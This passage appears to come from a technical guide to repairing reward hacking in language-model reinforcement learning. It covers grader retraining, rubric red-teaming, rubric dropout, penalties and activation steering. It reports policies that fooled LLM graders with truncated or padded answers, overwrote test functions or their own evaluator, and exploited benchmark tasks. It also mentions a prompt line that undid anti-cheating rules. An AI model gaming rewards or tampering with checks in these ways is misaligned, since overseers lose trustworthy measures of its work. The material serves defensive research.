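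Waiting for a second bad check avoids stopping a run because of noise, but it also gives the exploit more time to spread. In the medical run of Yang, Guo and colleagues, the decline was slow enough that 20 extra steps would have mattered little. In Prime Intellect's runs, the planted word went from rare to about half of all responses in roughly 20 steps. The developer should therefore save a copy of the policy at every check, so that it is possible to go back to one from before the exploit spread.

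When a run is paused, the developer should investigate before concluding that the agent is exploiting the reward, since a sudden rise can also come from real learning. Su's four steps are a good place to start. If the reports are worse, the developer should return to the checkpoint with the best reference score, which is step 100 in the example, and repair the reward before continuing. If both graders' scores are falling, the cause is probably something other than exploitation, such as too high a learning rate.

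When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest reference score, that score will tend to slightly overstate the checkpoint's quality. The developer should score the chosen checkpoint again on tasks that played no part in the choice. This bias grows if the developer restarts training many times and keeps the run that the reference grader scores highest. Because the reference grader was used to select the run, the final comparison then needs a different grader or human experts.

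## Repairing the reward once an exploit is found

A developer who has paused a run and found the exploit can change the grader, the rubric, the training signal or the model. It makes sense to start with the part that caused the problem. If the rubric has no criterion for factual correctness, for example, a grader that applies it more accurately won't help.

### Changing the grader

The simplest repair is to move an item from the grader to a code check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a test that removed the fixed checks from a reward. Accuracy on ordinary answers stayed about the same, at 95.3%, but the reward accepted 15.1% of answers that never reached a conclusion. Accuracy on ordinary answers alone would not have shown that the checks were needed.

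If code can't check the item, the developer can retrain the grader on examples of the exploit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues did this for the near-empty answers that had fooled many graders. They started with 160,000 graded answers released by an earlier project. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only the first sentence, which typically restates what the problem asks for, and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples.

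| Training of the 7B grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one question set | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| The same plus 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Ordinary grading examples accounted for most of the fall in the average, and the truncated answers mainly improved the worst case. If a policy wrote the worst string in 4% of the 256 responses at each step, its exposure would be 3.2 with the original grader, 1.2 after training on the ordinary examples and 0.3 after the full repair.

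None of the ten test strings appeared in the added examples, so the grader learned something more general than a list of banned phrases, but other strings may still work. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automatic search, run on six open-weight graders, for strings that a policy could plausibly write. The sets of strings it found had false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and question set, compared with 54% to 72% for the ten published strings. A developer should run a similar search on a retrained grader before trusting it.

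These are static tests, which can't show what a policy would find over thousands of attempts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also note that they covered only the openings of solutions, and that phrases near the end, such as a claim to have verified the result, need separate study. For the data-analysis agent, a developer could take good reports, delete the explanations but keep the headings and opening sentences, and label the affected rubric items as unmet, though nobody has tested this on reports.

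Switching to a stronger grader is easier than retraining, and it greatly reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical and science runs. But the stronger grader cost substantially more to run and couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out.

### Changing the rubric

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric by attacking it before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, uses several language-model agents. One round works like this:

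1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task, and names the defect.
2. The grader marks the answer. If it gets full marks, a second grader, which sees neither the rubric nor the marks, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair agent rewrites the rubric to catch the defect. It can consult a record of earlier attacks and repairs, so that it doesn't undo them.
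4. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the attacking answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

In one example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check for that error. The repair process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

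Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and counted how often the rubrics gave the better answer the higher score. They also ran the method with parts removed.

| Rubric | Average accuracy over nine test sets |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Repaired using described defects, without an attacking answer | 71.7% |
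| Repaired using answers without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| Full method | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric (the second row) achieved little. On one test set it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, probably because some of the defects it imagined led to criteria that penalised good answers. The full method barely lengthened the rubrics, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the gain came from better criteria.

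Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies with GRPO on rubrics from five methods. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a general test that corrects for answer length, Qwen2.5-3B beat a reference model 24.3% of the time after training on the repaired rubrics and 18.2% after training on the direct ones. The difference was smaller for the stronger Qwen3-4B, at 42.4% and 41.7%.

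These results show better policies but don't measure exploitation directly. GPT-4.1-mini graded the training answers and GPT-4.1 graded the final ones, so a habit that both models overrate would look like progress. In the main experiments, a single model served as the attacker, the second grader, the repair agent and the reviewer, so a defect it can't detect would remain after every round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that the second grader's mistakes can enter the rubric.

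After a failed run, a developer can use the exploit the policy found as the first attack, so the padded paragraph could go straight into step 2. A repaired criterion might then require the report to name each column with missing values and state whether the script dropped or filled in the rows. The data-analysis agent could no longer meet it by writing that missing values had received careful attention.

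### Changing the training signal

The method in *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, removes a random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. It leaves the grader and the rubric itself unchanged. The grader still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

All responses to a prompt must be graded on the same subset of rubric items because GRPO compares them with each other. Suppose two responses are identical copies of the plain data-analysis report, which scores 0.5 on the full rubric. If the first is graded without the limitations item, it scores 5/8, or 0.63. If the second is graded without the missing-values item, it scores 5/7, or 0.71, and training would reinforce the second copy and discourage the first.

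Dropout is meant to make narrow shortcuts unreliable. Suppose one response leads its group because of a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another because of four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the narrow lead disappears in half of the steps and the broad one in one step out of 16. The average lead is the same in both cases, but the broad lead gives a steadier signal. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

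They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions at several dropout rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference grader, scored the policy on HealthBench-Hard, whose questions and rubrics were not used in training. The scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600, by which time the policy trained without dropout was getting worse.

| Share of criteria removed | Reference grader's score | Credited criteria that the reference grader rejected, as a share of all criteria |
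|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| 20% | 28.7% | 39.5% |
| 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| 40% | 28.5% | 38.5% |
| 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| 60% | 27.7% | 37.8% |

Yang, Guo and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. Dropping too few leaves most shortcuts intact, while at 60% the remaining criteria probably no longer cover everything that makes an answer good. The evidence for exactly this range is weak, since each result comes from one run and most of the differences are small.

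The effect was larger on science questions. Removing half of the criteria raised the reference grader's average score on unfamiliar questions from 50.4% to 57.4%, with the largest gains on criteria for substance, such as comparisons and limitations. Dropout slowed the exploitation but didn't stop it, since the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

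Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and if dropout removes only one of them, the other keeps rewarding the same shortcut. At a dropout rate of 50%, dropping each criterion independently removes both copies a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so it removes both copies half of the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons.

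The only repeated runs show how uncertain such gains are. For Qwen3-4B on medical questions, two runs with ordinary dropout scored 26.2% and 23.1%, while two with Block Dropout scored 25.9% and 25.1%. The reported advantage of 2.8 points comes from comparing the 25.9% run with the 23.1% run. The policy trained without dropout scored 23.2%, so one of the ordinary dropout runs showed no benefit.

Dropout also works better on long rubrics than on short ones. The medical training rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, whereas the data-analysis rubric has four and could lose only one at a time. Padding would raise J by 0, 0.33, 0.38 or 0.50, depending on which item is missing. The average gain is still 0.30, so padding would be rewarded as much as before, but less consistently. In a mixed reward, this variation also changes the judged component's weight relative to the analytic one from step to step,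 unless the developer normalises each component separately.

A developer who can detect the exploit could instead penalise the flagged responses or leave them out of the update. Researchers compared these approaches by training Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could earn full reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without any repair, the trained policy did this 79% of the time. With a perfect detector, penalising the flagged responses cut the rate to about zero, and leaving them out cut it to 0.9%.

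Penalties were less dependable when the detector was imperfect. If an exploit earns 1 and the detector catches it 90% of the time, a penalty of 1 still leaves an average reward of 0.1, more than the 0 that an honest failure earns. The penalty has to exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to make the exploit worse than an honest failure. But a larger penalty also does more harm when the detector flags honest work. When the detector was an LLM grader, about half of its verdicts during training were wrong. The penalty reduced hacking but also noticeably lowered coding ability. One policy that kept hacking wrote much longer responses, on which this detector was less accurate.

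### Changing the model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) change a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while it works, without retraining it. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which a program can pass only by cheating. Using transcripts of earlier attempts, they compared the model's activations in sentences where it planned a hack with those in sentences where it declined to. The difference gives a direction, v, that points towards hacking.

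One way to use it is a cap:

new activation = h − max(0, p − τ) × v

where h is the activation, p is how far it points along v, and τ is the limit. Below the limit nothing changes, and above it the cap removes only the excess. A simpler method shifts every activation by the same amount, away from hacking.

They tested both methods on 30 tasks, with two attempts at each. They also gave the model the original tasks with correct tests, to see whether steering damaged its ability.

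| Method | Hacked the wrong tests | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap on the hacking direction, moderate limit | 3% | 77% |
| Cap on a direction found by optimisation, same limit | 2% | 63% |
| Constant shift along a direction found by optimisation, medium strength | 0% | 82% |
| Written rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

Most settings reduced hacking to between 0% and 3%. The effect on ability is less certain, because 60 attempts can't distinguish 75% from 82%.

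Written rules worked about as well as steering and are much simpler. But Meek and colleagues note that one sentence telling the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests undid most of the rules' benefit. They didn't run the steered models with that sentence, so it isn't clear that steering would have held up better.

Steering also helped on 309 non-coding tasks, though less cleanly. The strongest setting cut hacking from 42% to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. Capping or shifting activations leaves the flawed reward in place, so it is most useful for a model that is already deployed. It may also do little against padding, because the hacking direction comes from sentences in which the model commits to cheating, and a policy can pad a report without planning to deceive anyone.

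### Does a repair only move the exploit?

Repairing one flaw may just lead the policy to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern that a policy had exploited, another took off only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which frontier models, instructed to cheat, found confirmed exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some tasks had several exploits, so blocking one could leave others open.

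But some repairs have worked. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for agents, reports that a policy learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code until the LLM grader accepted them by mistake. The developers added one general check on style, and the hacking did not return in follow-up runs. The check applied to every task and ruled out a whole kind of output, whereas Lyu and colleagues had blocked only one pattern.

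A repair doesn't have to be perfect to prevent an exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an answer checker that wrongly accepted the word "python", which drove a policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a false positive worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. This fits the formula for average advantage, which also implies the same half-repaired flaw would still be dangerous on hard tasks.

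The objection therefore holds for narrow patches, especially on hard tasks, but repairs that cover a whole class of bad work do better than it implies. After each repair, the developer should search for new exploits and count how often the grader accepts them.

The developer should also confirm the repair by running it rather than asking a model whether it works. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a new test counted as a repair only if the correct program passed it and the exploit failed it. An LLM grader's judgments that a test blocked the exploit were wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. The grader marked seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was. A rubric repair can be checked in a similar way, by regrading the exploit in several new wordings along with good reports in every usual format.

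### Continuing or going back

Even a perfect repair may come too late for the current policy. Suppose the exploit makes up 98% of responses, the repaired grader always rejects it, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Then one response in 250 passes, so about 3% of groups of eight contain a pass, and the other 97% provide no training signal. If the developer goes back to a checkpoint where the exploit makes up 10% of responses, about 80% of groups contain a pass.

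An imperfect repair strengthens the case for returning to an earlier checkpoint. If the repaired grader still accepts the exploit 3% of the time, the late policy earns about 7.5 rewards for the exploit and one for honest work in each step of 256 responses. A policy that exploits in 2% of its responses would earn 0.15 for the exploit and 50 for honest work. The late policy might still recover, because an honest response is more likely to pass than an exploit, but it would waste many steps.

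A fall in hacking after the repair doesn't prove that the policy has recovered. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies that could overwrite their own evaluator. Their first attempts failed and hacking declined, but later attempts succeeded, most readily where honest solutions rarely earned reward. One model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

The best checkpoint to return to is usually the latest one in which the exploit is still rare, which may be earlier than the checkpoint with the best reference score. In the data-analysis run, the reference score peaked at step 100, but if many reports were already padded by then, step 50 would be safer. Restarting from the original model is reasonable if the exploit appeared almost immediately.

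Outputs from the run that exploited the reward need careful filtering before they are used as training examples. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that hacking in only about 1% of fine-tuning examples is enough to make the behavior return during reinforcement learning.

### Which repair to try first

The table combines these results with the earlier ones on stronger graders and on gates. No study has compared all of these repairs on the same exploit.

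| Symptom | First repair to try | Check before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts empty, unfinished or off-topic work | Have code reject such work, or retrain the grader on truncated examples | New wordings fail and short but correct work passes |
| The grader credits an item that code could check | Move the item to code | A deliberately defective copy loses the credit |
| The grader credits items that a reference grader rejects | Use a stronger grader, or retrain the current one on these mistakes | The two graders agree on the policy's latest work |
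| Reference graders prefer the new reports with the rubric but the old ones without it | Attack and repair the rubric, starting from the policy's own reports | The exploiting reports lose marks and good ones keep theirs |
| Reports converge on a template that satisfies many items of a long rubric | Remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step | The reference score stops falling in a trial run |
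| The judged score rises while the computed score falls | Add a gate or normalise the components separately | Better analysis earns a larger advantage than padding |
| The agent reads hidden answers or changes the scoring code | Remove its access | The old exploit fails when someone runs it |
| A model already in service cheats on tests | Add rules to its prompt, then try steering | Hacking falls and ordinary tasks still succeed |
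| The exploit remains common after a confirmed repair | Return to a checkpoint where it was rare | Most groups contain some honest work that passes |
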